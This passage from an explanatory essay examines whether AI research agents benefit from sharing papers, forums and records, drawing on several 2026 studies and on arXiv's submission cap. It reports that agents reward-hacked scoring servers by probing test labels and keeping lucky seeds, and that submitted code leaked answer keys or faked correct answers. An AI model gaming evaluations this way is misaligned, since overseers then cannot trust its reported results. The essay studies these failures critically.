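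These agents did not share an archive, but their error rates suggest how much one would depend on the agents that fill it. If a share r of papers has a mismatch, a review of five randomly chosen papers will include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − r)⁵

This is about 23% at Codex's rate of 5%, 84% at Claude Code's 31%, and more than 99% at Kimi Code's 77%.

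## What later experiments say about agents that share research

Schmidgall returned to the idea in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 study led with Rehaan Ahmad. Both work at alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints. AgentRxiv had connected three laboratories for two or three days, while the new study had 936 agents share a server for twelve weeks. Maier (2026) writes in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 35 groups of people ran the agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The study also calls these groups laboratories, though they were not copies of Agent Laboratory. People chose the topics, hardware and budgets, and were supposed to leave the coding, debugging and editing to the agents.

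The agents produced 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms. Torres (2026) notes in *No. 036* that each study came with its code and data. AgentRxiv's archive, by contrast, holds only the text of papers. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from, which makes it much harder to report a number that no program produced.

### Corrections and reviews

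In the first of the 35 laboratories, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before the study came out. They made 32 corrections, often within hours of announcing a result. Agents also recomputed main findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so most agents were willing to publish a negative result.

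But a number can match its output file even if the experiment was worthless. In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal whose agent referees read only the text of submissions. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each. When a credit outage stopped the referees, the editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

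The journal's text-only referees could barely tell flawed drafts from corrected ones. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those openly disclosed the limitation.

Their criticisms became much more useful when a guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and tested them on the deposited data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The automated reviewer in the audit by Luo and colleagues also needed the code and logs.

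The agents were worse at interpreting results than at checking them. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed. In a shared archive, such papers could lead later agents to avoid ideas that nobody has tested properly.

### Whether the agents built on one another

AgentRxiv's central claim is that agents make progress by building on each other's papers. If they do, citations should form long chains, with each paper citing an earlier one. Maier reports that the chains among the 936 studies were no deeper than expected from a random baseline. Citations are a rough measure, since an agent can cite a paper without using it. But the agents had twelve weeks and hundreds of papers to draw on, so the result is disappointing for the idea that a common server makes research cumulative.

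Sharing may even have narrowed the range of methods that AgentRxiv's laboratories tried. In controlled trials, agents that saw each other's scores converged on an early high-scoring solution instead of exploring others. Agents using AgentRxiv can also see each other's scores, because every paper reports its accuracy on the same 500 questions. Schmidgall and Moor did not measure how varied the laboratories' methods were, so it is unclear whether the same thing happened there.

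The study also compared 202 agent papers with matched human preprints. Two Gemini models rated the papers on a 10-point scale with authorship hidden. The agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher on experimental rigor and 2.08 higher on how well their claims fit the evidence, but 0.39 lower on novelty and 0.30 lower on significance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) summarizes this as more rigorous research than humans produce. That overstates the result, because the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

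The ratings may also be unreliable. In a separate test, all 21 text-only AI judges failed a simple check against papers with scrambled words, and the two Gemini raters also read only text.

The gap in novelty was wider within continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without erasing old ones, which was the agents' largest topic. Of their 125 core studies, 20% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 11% of the agents' studies and 76% of the human papers. Part of this gap comes from selection, because the human papers had all passed review at major conferences and the agents' studies had not gone through any such filter.

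### Nine agents with a common forum

Anthropic tried sharing on a single problem with a clear score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model provides the training labels for a stronger one. This is a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

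PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak model's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels, and S is the strong model's accuracy when trained with the method being tested. If W is 60% and C is 80%, a method that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in separate sandboxes but shared findings on a forum and could download each other's code. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 on a dataset of human preferences between pairs of chat responses. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

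The comparison favored the agents because they were free to invent new methods, while the researchers only tuned four from earlier work. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring server without limit, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set. AgentRxiv's laboratories had the same advantage on MATH-500.

The agents used this access for reward hacking. One method was to train with many random seeds, keep the luckiest model and use it to train the next. Another was to change the prediction for a single test item and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an agent that ignored the weak teacher on mathematics problems because the most common answer was usually right. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected, but Wen and colleagues found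 that agents kept inventing new ones after each fix.

The best method carried over to other datasets, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, an agent-designed method gained only 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic calls the method it tested there the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 was apparently never tested on the production system.

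Wen and colleagues did no run without a forum, so it is unknown how much of the 0.97 came from sharing. During development, they found that copying all findings into every agent's sandbox worked better than letting agents search a database, because agents that browsed files came across things they would not have known to search for. AgentRxiv relies on search, so its laboratories may have missed useful papers. However, this comparison comes from development logs, and Wen and colleagues did not repeat it at full scale.

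The researchers also tested whether agents need different starting points. In the main run, each agent began with its own vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their PGR was almost three times the human score but well below the main run's 0.97.

The forum may not have caused that. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a list of research ideas in advance, the list leaned heavily toward a few of the same directions. Copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas whether or not they communicate. AgentRxiv's three laboratories all ran on o3-mini with the same research direction, so adding laboratories may have increased variety less than one would expect.

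### Comparisons with and without sharing

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) ran the missing comparison in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*. Their system is a team of nine agents that share a record of the best program so far, every experiment and every dead end. The agents also criticize each other's proposals on a forum before using computing power on them. Gao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. In one version, each agent worked alone, without seeing the others' results. In another, the agents kept the shared record but could not comment on each other's work. The second version is closest to AgentRxiv, whose laboratories read each other's papers but never discuss them.

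| Task and measure | No sharing | Common record, no discussion | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which drugs block a heart channel (AUROC) | 0.853 | 0.819 | 0.867 |
| Predicting communication between cells (odds ratio) | 0.435 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins (correlation) | 0.784 | 0.714 | 0.873 |
| Training a small language model (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9833 | 0.9814 | 0.9777 |

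The full system beat the isolated agents on all four tasks, which is better evidence for sharing than anything in AgentRxiv. But the shared record by itself helped on only two tasks and hurt on the other two. On the blood-protein task, agents with the record but no discussion did clearly worse than agents with neither. This suggests that other agents' results can mislead as well as help, and that criticism before an experiment may be as useful as the record.

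Gao and colleagues give one score per version and task, without error bars, so a difference like 0.853 to 0.867 could easily be chance. Only the gap on the cell-communication task is too large to dismiss. Gao and colleagues also matched the computing power used for experiments but not the amount of text the models processed, so the full system may owe part of its lead to more reasoning per experiment.

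A second experiment in the same work suggests that teams search more widely than single agents. Gao and colleagues gave a team and a single agent the same well-tuned training program and list of dead ends. The team accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments, although one was only a new estimate of the noise in the starting score. The single agent found none in 100, mostly because it kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values.

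*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents EinsteinArena, a platform that gives agents open mathematical problems, a public leaderboard, a forum and a program that checks solutions. Any agent can download the leading solutions. By May 2026, agents there had set new records on 11 problems. The study had no comparison group of agents that worked without sharing, but the researchers could trace how one agent used another's work.

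One of these is the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. For circles, it is six. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 593 spheres. An agent called alpha_omega_agents posted an almost valid arrangement of 594, and another, KawaiiCorgi, reduced the remaining overlap to almost nothing. KawaiiCorgi then found that certain products of the coordinates were close to whole numbers, and rounding them gave an exactly valid arrangement. Bianchi and colleagues later had agents extend this arrangement to 604 spheres, so only the first of the eleven added spheres came directly from the open exchange.

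This is a much clearer case of building on earlier work than SDA, which hasn't been shown to draw on AgentRxiv's archive. The agents exchanged solutions instead of papers, and a program could check each solution exactly, so KawaiiCorgi didn't have to trust the agent it borrowed from. Few research questions allow such exact checking. Even here, Bianchi and colleagues had to strengthen the checking program repeatedly, and they worry that a public leaderboard encourages agents to chase quick gains.

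### Raising a score and doing research

All this bears on a larger dispute about whether AI agents can speed up AI development. Wen and colleagues argue that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle do months of human research in hours. Anthropic suggests that the number of ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. Bianchi and colleagues see a shared platform as a lasting memory that lets later agents build on promising results instead of starting over.

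In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that most of the evidence comes from tasks with a fixed score, where someone has already decided what counts as progress. Much of research consists of choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognizing when to start again.

To test this, they took the research questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model for tables was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

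The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. They showed no significant reward hacking and dropped attractive claims that failed their tests, which is a large improvement on the invented results in AgentRxiv.

The agents' judgment was much weaker. They began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the human authors', but rejected them after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

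Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but they had not yet tested newer models such as Claude Fable 5. They also did not test agents that share research. A shared archive could keep agents from repeating each other's mistakes, but if agents give up on good ideas after weak tests, it would also spread those premature conclusions.

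How much this matters depends on what AI development mostly consists of, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If companies make progress mainly by improving results on well-defined measures, agents could speed up that progress considerably without writing good papers.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. The rise is striking, but the figure doesn't measure speed or show whether Claude led the open-ended projects or the ones with a clear score.

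### Where AI-written papers go

AgentRxiv runs on a researcher's own computer, but there are also public venues for AI-written papers, such as aiXiv and AiraXiv. A newer one, MoltJournal, addresses some of the problems with agent reviewers. Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam started it in November 2026. As Torres describes it, agents earn the right to publish by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate. Where possible, a paper's reviewers run on models from different families, which should make them less likely to miss the same errors. MoltJournal still depends on agents reviewing well, and the 936-agent study found that they do so reliably only when they run the code.

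Preprint servers for human researchers are already struggling with the volume of submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew about sixfold over the same two years, according to *No. 028* (Torres, 2026). arXiv allows authors to use AI as a tool, but it no longer assumes that the effort of writing papers will limit how many a person submits.

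Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per month, which Boboris calls a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. 闻乐 (2026) explains in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that rejected papers count toward the limit because they also take up moderators' time. AgentRxiv's single laboratory wrote 40 papers in about two days, and one person would now need 20 months to submit them all.

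The limit applies only to the submitter, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Jones, 2026) reports that arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the new rule, which was another record. That is 4.4% more than in September, though the increase might have been larger without the limit.
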